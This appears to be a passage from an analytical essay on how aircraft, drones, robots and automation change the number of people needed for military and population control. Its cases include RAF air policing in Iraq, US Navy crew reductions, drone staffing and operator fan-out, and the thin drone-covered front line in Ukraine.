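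A deeper criticism is that bombing punished people without governing them. *The Royal Air Force in Iraq* (Sluglett, 1976) describes how the government tried in 1923 to collect taxes around Samawa, in the south, for the first time in many years. The district was poor but calm enough for British officers to travel freely. One of them, John Glubb, reported that the tribes were short of water because a powerful sheikh had diverted the channels, and he advised the government to talk to local leaders. The government instead summoned several sheikhs at 48 hours' notice and demanded money as a guarantee of good behaviour. Two of the three who came said they had long ago lost control of their tribes. The RAF then bombed the area for two weeks, killing 144 people. Sluglett concludes that air attack was so quick and simple that it became a substitute for administration.

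The same history contains some evidence that the bombing reduced the number of police Iraq needed. In 1925 small police columns, accompanied by aircraft, counted the sheep around Samawa for the animal tax and met no resistance. Five years later a British officer there wrote that whole sections of the tribes might help their relatives against the police if they did not fear being bombed. Sluglett takes the two-year delay before the count as a sign that the first operation had achieved little. Perhaps so, but a few policemen were then able to do a job that aircraft could not do and that might otherwise have taken a battalion.

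### Which parts a machine could supply

Machines can replace a mobile reserve more easily than any other part of a force. A government that can reach any district quickly does not need a strong garrison in each one. In Iraq, levies held most of the outlying districts while the aircraft and the remaining British troops stayed in a few safe places. Corum thinks a couple of aircraft could support an army column as well as a cavalry battalion could. Drones can do the same with nobody on board, although they still need crews and mechanics. The reduction in troops is largest in open country with few roads, where soldiers on foot are slow, and smaller in cities, where police can arrive in minutes anyway.

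Machines can also create fear of reprisal, but that fear reduces the number of people needed for control only if the population believes that obedience will keep them safe. The government therefore has to know who disobeyed, and RAF crews rarely did. Lal (1992), in *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control*, stresses that everyone was a target from the air, and Corum reports that crews sometimes attacked friendly villages by mistake. Of 182 bombs that the RAF dropped on India's north-western frontier in November 1928, 102 missed the target villages. Modern weapons, including the armed drones now in use over Haiti, are far more accurate, but the government still has to identify who disobeyed. Fear can also turn into support for the other side, which is why the British banned the bombing of villages when Mahmud returned from exile and rebelled again in 1930–31.

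Local collaborators are much harder to replace with machines. They knew the language and the families, and their neighbours had reasons to obey them that had little to do with force. *What Went Wrong When the British Tried Nation-Building in Iraq* (Cole, 2004) explains that the British tried to rule the Iraqi countryside through tribal sheikhs. Churchill told Parliament that aircraft and levies would be "quite useless but for policy", by which he meant an Arab government that Iraqis would accept. Cameras and translation software can supply some of the information that collaborators gave, but not a headman's standing in the village. According to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931), British officers in frontier districts also told the High Commissioner why local officials were asking for military action. Without such officers, a government may not know whether the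 people it is bombing are rebels or victims of a corrupt tax collector.

A ruler with limited aims needs fewer people, even without machines, because there is less work to do. In much of Iraq, the government wanted taxes and an end to raiding, and it left daily life largely to the tribes. Germany at first wanted order and supplies from Denmark and let Danes run the rest. A ruler who wants to know what people say in private, as the East German Stasi did, has much more work to do, so colonial India's low ratio of forces to population is a poor guide to how many people that ruler would need.

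## Smaller crews on ships, aircraft and vehicles, and the staff behind them

The US Navy has been trying for more than twenty years to run warships with fewer sailors, and auditors have traced where much of the work went. Ships are a useful comparison because a crew at sea does many of the same kinds of work as a security force on land, such as standing watch, repairing machines and being ready for emergencies. The newer ships carry fewer people, but the Navy had to restore some of the sailors it had cut and pay contractors for work that sailors used to do. Keeping one drone on patrol has taken more than 150 people, even though none of them are on board.

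### Automating a warship

The Navy's plan to shrink the crew of its Zumwalt class of destroyers was unusually ambitious. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003), written while the ship was still being designed, reports that the Navy wanted a crew 60 to 70 percent smaller than that of the previous class, and that the designers went through the older ship's duties looking for ones they could combine or drop.

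| Work | Older destroyer | Zumwalt design |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering posts on each watch | 9 | 1 |
| Officer of the deck, lookouts, messenger and signallers | 8 | 1 |
| All posts on each watch | 61 | 20 |
| People needed to fill those posts | 163 | 60 |
| People needed for refuelling at sea | 57 | 9 |
| Weekly hours of cooking, supply and administration | 5,500 | 833 |

Sensors would monitor the engines, so nobody would have to stand watch in the engine room. An automated system would put out fires and stop them spreading, a job that takes many sailors on older ships. Sailors would replace broken parts instead of repairing them, and experts on shore would advise them over a data link. Each post at sea needs three people, compared with about five on land, because sailors live on board and don't get weekends off.

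Some of the crew reductions that appear to come from automation may come from dropping old rules. Putting one person on the bridge instead of eight required a change in the Navy's rules as well as cameras and electronic logs. The Military Sealift Command, whose civilian mariners run supply ships, used 9 people at each station for transferring cargo at sea, while the Navy required 20.

The Zumwalt destroyer's crew grew after the ship was built. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG-51 and DDG-1000 Destroyer Programs* (2017) still gave a planned crew of 142, compared with roughly 300 on older destroyers and cruisers. The U.S. Navy's *Destroyers (DDG 1000)* (2023) gives 197. Defense Daily's *Navy Manning Up the DDG-1000 Zumwalt* reports that an earlier increase of 17 sailors was for propulsion engineering and computer networks, systems that were supposed to save labour. The table compares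 the Zumwalt with two other classes. The carrier figures come from GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding*, and those for the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters, come from two other GAO audits, *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) and *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022).

| New class | Crew of older ships | Planned crew | Later crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zumwalt destroyer | about 300 | 142 | 197 |
| Littoral Combat Ship | about 170 (frigate) | 55 to 60 | about 70 |
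| Ford aircraft carrier | 5,200 | 4,476 | 4,656 to 4,758 |

All three classes kept much of the planned reduction. The Zumwalt has about a third fewer sailors than the older destroyers, although it is much larger, and the Ford has roughly a tenth fewer people than earlier carriers. GAO attributes the increases mainly to automated systems that were less reliable than the Navy had assumed. The Navy's cost estimators had taken the small crews as given and never calculated what would happen if the automation fell short.

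It is still unclear whether the crew that runs the Zumwalt on an ordinary day is large enough to save it after a hit. *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), says the Navy has neither funded nor scheduled a trial of how the ship withstands underwater explosions. Damage tests in 2022 left important questions open, and the Navy has only three of these ships to learn from.

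### Where the Littoral Combat Ship's work went

The Navy planned to run the Littoral Combat Ship with a core crew of 40 and another 15 to 20 sailors for its mission equipment, such as mine-hunting gear. It would carry no administrative staff, and contractors would fly out to do most of the routine maintenance. When the first ship, USS Freedom, went to Singapore in 2013, the Navy added ten sailors to the core crew. The core crew still slept only about six hours a day, compared with a Navy standard of eight, according to GAO. They also relied heavily on the mission sailors, including engineers who had come to look after small boats. Between two and six contractors were on board throughout the voyage out. Engineers in the crew told GAO that the ship would not have got under way without the contractors.

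The Navy later merged the two groups into a single crew of about 70, nearly 60 percent smaller than a frigate's. Each ship now has two crews, which take turns every four or five months, so it needs about 140 sailors, only 18 percent fewer than a frigate with one crew. The Navy also planned to group the ships in fours, with one in each group reserved for training. If the training ship's single crew is the same size as the others, a group's seven crews total about 490 sailors, or 163 for each of the three ships that can deploy, almost as many as on the frigate.

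This calculation makes the new ship look somewhat worse than it should, because a ship with two crews can spend more of the year at sea. Sailors per day at sea would be a better measure. But a frigate can take on several kinds of mission at once, while the new ship carries equipment for one. In 2022 GAO found that the new class had not shown it could perform its missions and depended on other warships to protect it in combat.

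None of these figures includes the contractors. The Navy expected maintenance to cost $7.1 million per ship per year, but GAO put the actual cost at $21 million. Some of that money buys parts and travel, but if half of the extra $13.9 million paid for labour, at an assumed $200,000 per worker, it would employ about 35 people, or half a crew. Sailors also had to escort the contractors around the ship for security and safety.

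The Navy has been trying to move maintenance from contractors back to sailors. Admiral Michael Gilday, then its chief, told Defense News he wanted a "sailor-centric" way of maintaining the ships (*Cannibalized parts, systems that sailors can't fix*, 2021). Navy officials estimated that new teams of sailors could take over 95 percent of the contractors' routine and intermediate maintenance. GAO doubted this was feasible, partly because the manufacturers owned some of the technical data needed for repairs. Contractors and sailors would both do the same jobs during the handover.

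The Navy also cut crews on ships it already had, under a programme called "optimal manning". Spending on personnel fell, but GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that higher maintenance costs offset the saving. Navy officials attributed the higher costs to both smaller crews and longer deployments, and GAO did not separate the two effects. In 2010 the Navy concluded that the cuts had made its ships less ready and began to restore the crews. A later study of how sailors spend their week led the Navy to add another 32 people, about 10 percent, to the required crew of its standard destroyer. According to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024), crew shortages contributed to fatal collisions in 2017.

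### Tanks with three people and ships with none

The best-known way to cut a crew on land is the autoloader, a mechanism that loads shells into a tank's gun. It replaces one of four crew members, which is why the Soviet T-72 has a crew of three while the American M1, loaded by hand, has four. A human loader also helps repair broken tracks and stand guard at night, so without one the other three have to share that work. At McGrath's range of 1.6 to 3 support staff per fighter, a crew of four has about 6 to 12 support staff. Removing the loader without cutting support staff therefore reduces the combined total by only 6 to 10 percent.

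Defiant, a 180-foot vessel that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had christened by August 2025, has no space for a crew at all. Such a ship needs no bunks, kitchens or people standing watch, but its machinery has to run for long periods without anyone on board to repair it. The Navy has overestimated the reliability of its equipment before. It assumed that more than 4,000 parts on its Virginia-class submarines would never need maintenance, and many of them are failing, according to GAO. Crewless ships are likely to need fewer people overall only if their equipment is much more reliable than that, or if the ships are cheap enough to replace when they break.

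Uncrewed combat aircraft are at a similar stage. Two American prototypes meant to accompany crewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. They have no pilot on board, but people still have to fuel, arm and repair them, so the number of aircraft one person can direct does not determine how many people it takes to keep them flying.

### How many people a drone needs

In December 2011, David S. Cloud of the Los Angeles Times reported that, according to the Air Force, it took 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours and 300 for the larger Global Hawk (cited in Tickergrail, 2011). An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people per mission. Major Richard Johnson, an Air Force spokesman, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that one continuous patrol took about 170 people for Predators or Reapers and around 260 for a Global Hawk.

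Most of these people do not fly aircraft. The Predator's 20 pilots and sensor operators are about an eighth of its 168 people. About 160 of the 260 people behind a Global Hawk patrol were analysts who interpreted its images. Without the analysts, a patrol would need around 100 people, close to Cloud's upper limit for an F-16 mission. Johnson warned against comparing even the two kinds of drone with each other, because they collect such different amounts of information.

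The comparison with the F-16 depends on the unit of measurement, and the drone looks wasteful when people are counted per aircraft. Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, who ran Air Force training, said that crewed aviation needed about 1.5 people per aircraft, while a drone took about 10 at any given time. Navy Matters (2018), a blog critical of Navy procurement, cited this as proof that drones need seven times as many people, but Kwast was presumably counting mainly those who fly, since an F-16 clearly needs more than 1.5 people once mechanics are included.

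Per hour of flight, the result can be the opposite:

**people per daily flight hour = people employed / hours flown per day**

The Predator's 168 people provide 24 hours of flight a day, or 7 people per hour. Suppose that an F-16 mission lasts three hours and takes 100 people. With one mission a day, that is 33 people per hour, and with four it is about 8. The same 100 people would have to provide more than 14 hours a day to match the Predator, and that count probably leaves out most of the analysts. Whether this is the right measure depends on the job. A three-hour flight is enough to drop one bomb on a known target, so the drone's other 21 hours would add nothing.

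For watching a town or a border, a drone needs fewer people per hour in the air than a fighter does. But few governments ever kept fighters over a town all day, so a drone patrol mostly adds to the number of people they need.

In *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (2024), Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, describes how the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, came to need so many people. At first the drones seemed to reduce staffing, because a few two-person crews could do the work of many flights by crewed aircraft. Then the Air Force realised that the same flight could photograph a much wider area and intercept signals, and it hired analysts to use the material. Watling writes that by the 2010s as many as 150 people could be involved in one Reaper patrol. Software has since reduced that number, though he does not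 say by how much, and the analysis staff is still much larger than the one that used to support aerial reconnaissance.

### The case against leaner armies

Watling uses the Reaper as part of a wider argument against generals who hope that robots will make up for poor recruitment. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some tasks need a minimum number of people, however good their equipment is.
2. A robot that takes over other tasks still needs people near it.
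3. Putting the robots in specialist units reduces the number of people per weapon, but those units then need more people for repair, recovery and software.
4. Better machines make new work possible, and that work takes people.
5. An enemy will jam and attack the machines, so the army needs specialists to protect them.

Robots therefore move soldiers around without reducing their number.

Watling illustrates the opening steps with an infantry squad of 12 soldiers in three teams. Two teams assault the enemy, and they must keep all their soldiers because a tracked robot cannot storm a trench, climb into a building or deal with prisoners. The third team provides covering fire, which a robot machine gun can do better than a person. But Watling has seen such robots keep shooting at targets they had already hit and get stuck at a farm gate, so someone has to supervise them. That person needs a companion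 in case of injury. The soldier flying the squad's drone should not be alone either, because the goggles block any view of what is happening nearby. The squad ends up much more lethal but about the same size.

In a larger unit, two people could supervise the fire of a whole platoon of anti-tank robots, but those two people have to sleep. Robots also get stuck in soft ground, as Watling has seen in trials in Britain and the United States, and they are too heavy to lift out. The battalion therefore needs a recovery vehicle with its own crew and mechanics. It also needs people who can fix software.

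The argument is convincing about the squad, but it doesn't show how many squads an army needs. If robots made each squad twice as effective, the army might do the same job with half as many. Watling also gives no numbers for the extra mechanics and programmers, so they may cancel only part of the saving, as happened on the Zumwalt. The point about enemy interference is much weaker for a government whose opponents have no jammers or drones.

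The minimum numbers are hard to reduce for controlling a population, though, because much of the work is searching buildings and handling prisoners. Watling's robot can do neither, and doubling a squad's firepower does not let it search more than one house at a time.

### The case for substitution

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, makes the opposite case in *Drone Substitutes*. The paper proposes replacing some of the large American garrisons in Europe with drone units that fly in when needed. Long-endurance drones would watch for a Russian attack, smaller battalions would launch swarms of cheaper drones, and allied armies would supply most of the ground troops. Jensen defines a substitute as anything that can replace or offset what another force does for a particular mission, within limits of time, risk and politics.

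This answers Watling by holding the mission constant instead of the unit's abilities. A drone unit does not need to do everything an armoured brigade does if the mission is only to deter an invasion. Moving soldiers home also reduces the number of soldiers needed, because the army no longer has to rotate people through the posts it closes abroad.

Jensen's essay gives no staffing figures for the drone units. If its long-endurance drones needed as many people as the Air Force's, 20 continuous patrols would take 3,400 people, nearly as many as a US armoured brigade. Jensen wants to put many of the units in the reserves, which lowers the wage bill but leaves the reservists on the payroll. The essay borrows the economic term "elasticity of substitution", a measure of how easily one input can replace another without a loss of output. Its main example, a drone that can carry different equipment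 for different missions, shows that one drone can replace another but gives little evidence on whether drones can replace soldiers.

The plan also depends on allies with their own armies, much as the RAF in Iraq depended on local levies and police. A ruler facing a hostile population at home may have no such forces to rely on.

To test whether Watling or Jensen is right, an army would have to give two forces the same task, such as holding a district for a year, and equip only one of them with robots. It would then have to count everyone on the payroll, including analysts, contractors, reservists and people between tours, and keep counting after the machines began to break down. Neither Watling nor Jensen cites such a comparison. The closest evidence comes from the Navy's ships, and it suggests that counting too early is a serious mistake. In 2003 the Zumwalt looked likely to cut crew by 60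 to 70 percent, but twenty years later the reduction on board was about a third.

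## How many machines one operator can run

How far remotely operated machines reduce the number of people needed depends largely on fan-out, the number of machines one operator can run at once. In a field exercise, one operator directed more than 170 robots. But in Ukraine in 2026, most operators still ran a single machine, and the best-documented group had five machines. These figures leave out the people who charge, load and repair the machines.

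### The fan-out formula

Two quantities determine fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it. With these, the formula is:

**fan-out ≈ neglect time / interaction time + 1**

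Suppose a robot patrols alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. The fan-out is 9/1 + 1, or 10. The operator spends a minute on each robot in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

The first increases in the number of machines per operator save the most staff. Keeping 100 such machines running takes 100 operators on duty if each runs one machine, ten if each runs ten, and one if a single operator runs them all. The first increase frees 90 people and the second only nine. By then most of the remaining staff are probably technicians, whose number depends on how many machines there are and how often they break.

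### When several machines need help at once

Real machines get stuck at random, rather than taking turns like the robots in the example. The table uses the same averages, 9 minutes of working alone and 1 minute of help, but both times vary according to an exponential distribution, the usual assumption in queueing theory.

| Robots per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
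|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds |
| 7 | 64% | 58 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |

Whether ten robots per operator is still acceptable depends on what the robots are doing. A supply robot stuck behind a log can wait two minutes for help, but a drone that has just lost sight of an armed man needs it sooner. Emergencies also tend to happen at the same time. If a jammer or a riot affects all ten robots at once, the last one waits nine minutes.

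Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argued in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that any estimate of fan-out has to include such waits. Besides time in the queue, they counted the time an operator takes to notice a problem and work out what is going on. They found that this second delay reduced the number of vehicles one person could handle by 36 percent, even in a highly automated system where the operator only dealt with exceptions. The same reduction would bring the ten robots down to about six.

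Tasks that need constant judgement have the lowest fan-out. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a remote robot on a simulated search-and-rescue task while also solving puzzles. The fan-out was 1.66 when the robot could not make its own plans and 2.30 when it could. At 1.66, a single robot took up 60 percent of the person's time, so one person could not have run two properly. Olsen and Wood tested a simpler search, in which users only had to assign destinations to simulated robots. The benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014).

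One operator can run many more of the newer machines when their tasks are narrow. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed how often a person had to rescue robots that were learning to handle objects such as a test tube. Ten robots would have used between 9 and 31 percent of one operator's time, which implies a fan-out of more than 30 even on the most demanding task. These figures are projected from tests with a single robot, and the paper warns that averages don't limit how many robots might need help at once. Drones that inspect structures seem to need more attention. In the pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and it took 38 seconds to take manual control after a collision warning or a lost GPS signal. If every request took that long, one pilot could run about seven drones.

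### One operator and 174 robots

The formula assumes that the operator deals with robots one by one, but swarm software lets a person give one order to a whole group. Ordering 30 drones to search a district takes no longer than ordering one, because the software divides the streets among them.

In a programme called OFFSET, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA sent swarms of small aircraft and ground robots into mock towns on military bases, where conditions were much harder than in a laboratory. The site of the final exercise, in November 2021, was about 300 metres across and had about 45 buildings, as well as power lines and trees. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one operator controlled 174 machines there, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator could start a mission with nine orders, drawing search areas and routes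 on a map with a mouse.

The operator was part of a team of 13 or 14 people, or about one person for every 13 machines. A commander decided what the swarm should do, an engineer watched for faults, and a field officer ran the launch area with eight or nine helpers. A network specialist from the radio supplier also took part. A swarm that needed no operator would have reduced the team by only one. Some of the helpers were there because the test had safety rules, and Taranta and colleagues expect fewer to be needed in future. The missions lasted three and a half hours at most, so the team didn't need a second shift.

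One person directed 174 robots, but the robots' job was simplified. They mostly looked for printed barcode tags, which stood in for people, bombs and buildings and marked each one as hostile, friendly or harmless. Errors in sensing and positioning kept the ground robots from entering buildings, so the robot team mostly took part in the opening reconnaissance and not in the raid that followed.

A second OFFSET team estimated its swarm commander's workload. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that the commander could complete missions with 100 robots, although the estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. This is good evidence that one person can supervise 100 robots for the length of a mission, but weaker evidence about whether one person can do so for a whole shift, day after day.

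Launching and servicing the machines may be easier to automate than it looks. At the final exercise, Taranta and colleagues also tried a trailer that stored drones, charged them, and moved them to and from two launch pads on its roof. Drones would have to wait for a pad if a hundred needed to leave at once, but the trailer suits a few drones that take turns flying all day, which is closer to what a police force would want. People still have to repair the drones and the trailer.

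### Aircraft, ground robots and sensors in late 2026

Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it has strong reasons to increase the number of machines each operator can run. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, told Defense One (2025) that its software had reduced the team for a drone mission from nine people to three, made up of a navigator, a planner and an operator. According to the 2026 magazine article *Stronger together*, Swarmer's first reported success used one scout drone and two bombers. If the usual team of three ran it, that is one machine per person, though the same work had previously taken three times as many people. The company's founder said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) that one operator could potentially control 20 drones or more, but that the number was lower in practice, mainly because people had to prepare each drone by hand.

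Heavy bomber drones are the clearest case of a higher fan-out in combat. Their targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, uses route-planning software so that one pilot can run up to five bombers. The pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike. With 50 minutes of flying and 5 minutes of attention per bomber, the formula would allow 11. The unit probably stays well below that because bombers on the same raid reach their targets at about the same time, and their limited batteries don't let them wait long for the pilot.

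Cargo drones follow the same pattern. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map, the software plans routes for the whole group, and the operator takes over only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't say how many drones each operator ran or whether the battalion also received more of them, so the doubling doesn't show how many drones one operator can control.

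Larger surveillance aircraft can share an operator too. In June 2026 Aviation Week reported a trial by the manufacturer Aeronautics in which one person ran four Orbiter 4 drones from one control station. One was watching the area, another was circling nearby, a third was on its way and the fourth was flying home. With only one or two aircraft over the area, a force would get far less than four times the surveillance, but it would no longer need a separate operator for each aircraft in transit.

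These groups were still exceptions. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a July 2026 commentary from RUSI, the London institute where Watling works, reports that one person can now control 100 drones, but that nobody had used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. It adds that drivers, bomb assemblers, engineers, and specialists in communications and jamming support each operator. Interceptors, the small drones that ram other drones, each needed one pilot in spring 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $1,200 drone is getting an upgrade*, and control of several at once was still in development.

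Ground robots had made less progress. Those made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid drove themselves only over short stretches where the radio link failed. An operator drove them the rest of the time, so each operator could run only about one robot. An officer in a Ukrainian drone brigade told the defence outlet Oboronka, Euromaidan Press' source, that launching drones automatically from ground robots increased the number of people needed.

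Fixed sensors are at the other extreme, since nobody has to steer them. If a camera raises an alarm once every eight hours and each alarm takes two minutes to check, the formula gives a fan-out of about 240. With an alarm every 20 minutes, the fan-out drops to 11. The fan-out for a camera or motion detector therefore depends mostly on how often it raises a false alarm.

### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis show how high the ratio of machines to operators can go in a large commercial service. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. With a relief factor of five, keeping 70 people on duty would require about 350 employees, or between eight and nine cars per employee.

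Some of those cars are parked or charging at any moment, so distance is a fairer measure. The fleet drives over four million miles a week. Assuming an average speed of 15 miles an hour, human drivers would need about 267,000 hours to cover that distance. Waymo's assistants are on duty for a total of 11,760 hours a week, about a twenty-third as long. That total excludes cleaners and mechanics, but an ordinary taxi company needs them too.

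Waymo needs so few assistants because they give advice only when a car requests help, instead of watching the cars. The car's software may reject that advice. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Markey's office that its assistants cannot drive the trucks remotely either. This works because a car that needs help can usually stop and wait, the roads have markings, and the passengers want the car to arrive. A drone over a hostile district drains its battery while it waits, and people below may be trying to bring it down.

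### What keeps the number low

Much of what manufacturers call autonomy covers only part of a mission. For instance, a module from the Ukrainian company Dwarf Engineering can fly a drone to a chosen point, keep an object in view and hit it even after the link is lost, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones*. A person still has to find the object and decide to attack it. A machine with autonomy over a whole mission would search, choose, act and return by itself.

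A system that guides a drone in the last seconds of its flight can still reduce the number of pilots needed, even if each pilot flies only one drone at a time. The developer of one such system told Oboronka that it made a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. If so, a pilot would need only a quarter to a half as many flights to get the same result.

Jamming affects staffing because a drone that needs its pilot is lost when the link fails. One answer is to let the drone fly on alone, which also lets one operator run more drones. Another is to guide it through a long cable, which defeats jamming, but the drone still needs its pilot. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable-guided drones rose from about a fifth of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses to 70 percent. Large groups of drones can also overload their own radio network, as happened on Swarmer's early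 missions, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

The main obstacle was a lack of onboard computing power until about 2015, when suitable small chips appeared. By 2026 the problem was mostly cost. The head of Sine Engineering, another Ukrainian developer, estimated that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a simpler night drone flown by a pilot. An army that loses thousands of drones may find it cheaper to train more pilots, unless each better drone replaces several simple ones.

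Rough ground and uncertainty about who is hostile both shorten neglect time, which is how long a machine can work without an operator's attention. The ground robots in Ukraine drive on cratered dirt tracks that look different after every bombardment. Telling a fighter from a bystander is harder still, particularly for a government whose opponents wear ordinary clothes and live among everyone else, so the machine has to keep referring these decisions to a person.

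Requiring a person to approve each strike adds little work, but someone must always be available to do it. If a group of drones finds a possible target every half hour and each decision takes a minute, the approver is busy about 3 percent of the time. Staffing the post around the clock still takes about five people, though several groups could share it if their targets rarely appeared at the same time. Small Wars Journal (August 2026) discussed a reported test in which the machine made the final decision, contrary to current American practice. Letting machines decide everywhere would eliminate the five jobs at each post, but not the jobs of the people who load, launch and repair the drones.

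## Aerial drones and the thinner front line in Ukraine

Along much of its front, Ukraine has only five or six infantry soldiers per kilometre, where an army would once have placed several hundred. Small drones make this possible by watching the ground between positions and attacking almost anyone who crosses it. But the Ukrainian armed forces still have about a million people, and some soldiers who would once have been in the trenches now fly, arm and repair drones. Some Russian soldiers still get through, and it takes infantry to clear them out.

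### How drones fill the gaps

In a traditional defence, each position covers the ground in front of its neighbours with rifles and machine guns, so a gap wider than the guns' range lets an attacker through. Ukraine covers these gaps with drones. One drone crew watches for movement and streams the video to a command post. Other crews then send drones that drop bombs, or FPV (first-person view) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target.

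Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American research institute, estimated on ChinaTalk's podcast *WarTalk*, recorded in spring 2026, that Ukrainian infantry average five or six per kilometre of front, perhaps fewer, with more in towns. Their positions are often 500 metres to a kilometre apart, hidden in tree lines and basements. Commanders tell them not to shoot unless a Russian comes within 20 or 30 metres, because firing shows the position to any drone overhead. They mostly watch, and call in drones when they see someone. Lee and Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, had already found as few as six per kilometre in some sectors in the summer of 2025, according to Trench Art's *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones*.

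Some of this thinning happens because Russian drones make it too dangerous to put many soldiers in one place, and has little to do with drones doing the infantry's work. Maurin (2026), in *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine*, describes fighting near Pokrovsk with a volunteer platoon in January 2025. Eight of its soldiers entered an 80-metre trench and were out of action within a day, and the next four lasted less than ten minutes. A few hundred metres away, six riflemen in two camouflaged holes held out for ten days against the same assault, while a drone brought them supplies. This is a single case, and the Russians knew in advance where the trench was, but more soldiers would probably have meant more casualties. A government whose opponents have no drones would not have this reason to spread its troops out.

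### The kill zone

Soldiers call the belt on either side of the front the kill zone, because drones, mines and artillery hit most of what moves there. It was 3 to 5 kilometres deep in 2023–24, according to a Ukrainian drone officer in Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?*. In February 2025 Ukraine grouped its five best drone units into a project called the Drone Line, meant to create a zone 10 to 15 kilometres deep, according to the Polish research centre OSW (2025). By May 2026 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, estimated the depth at 25 kilometres or more on both sides, in an interview quoted by Low (2026). In October *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre 2026) gave a depth of 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres).

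Brovdi's figure reflects how far out drones regularly fly and hit targets, which is less than their maximum range. The danger varies greatly with distance. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, found in Ukrainian army statistics that most FPV kills happened within 3 kilometres of the forward positions. Farther out, drones mainly keep vehicles away. According to Lee, soldiers may have to walk as much as 25 kilometres to reach a position. Attackers also arrive on foot, in small numbers, so a few defenders have a chance of stopping those who survive the walk.

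Estimates of the share of casualties that drones cause have risen steeply. The French Institute of International Relations put the share at less than 10 percent in 2022 and up to 80 percent in 2025, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, also gives about 80 percent, and reports that drones provide 86 percent of the information Ukrainian commanders use for targeting. Later in 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Second drone brigade in two months* put the share of Russian casualties caused by drones at about 96 percent.

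UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Adapts as the War Pushes Both Armies Toward Their Limits* quotes a conflicting estimate that artillery causes up to 40 percent of Russian casualties. Drone crews film their attacks, so their successes are probably easier to count than those of a gun crew several kilometres away. Drone crews may also overstate their results. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as public claims suggested.

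The chief surgeon of the Ukrainian corps at Pokrovsk told Lee that small arms caused only about 2 percent of the casualties there. The army would still need infantry even if drones caused every casualty. Like officers in a jail, riflemen have to be present for the worst moment, such as when fog grounds the drones or a Russian soldier reaches the position unseen.

### Where the people went

A basic Ukrainian drone team has three people: a pilot, a spotter and a technician, according to a section commander in Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots*. The spotter fits the explosive before each flight. One unit trains its spotters in two weeks, according to Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025). Many teams also have a navigator, who follows the map and the video from reconnaissance drones. RSI Europe, a drone company,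 considers the navigator the central figure, because a pilot in goggles cannot keep track of the wider battle. Each attack therefore takes three or four people near the front, as well as the crew of the drone that found the target.

Russian staffing plans assign many people to these crews. According to FPRI's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026), Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army organised its attack drones along 32 kilometres of front in the summer of 2025. It authorised 165 people to cover the first 5 kilometres beyond the Ukrainian line and 293 to cover the next 5. That is 14 people per kilometre of front, more than twice Lee's figure for Ukrainian infantry, not counting the elite units that struck deeper. By autumn, the larger Russian grouping that included this army had about 1,700 drone crews, or about 5,100 people if each crew had three.

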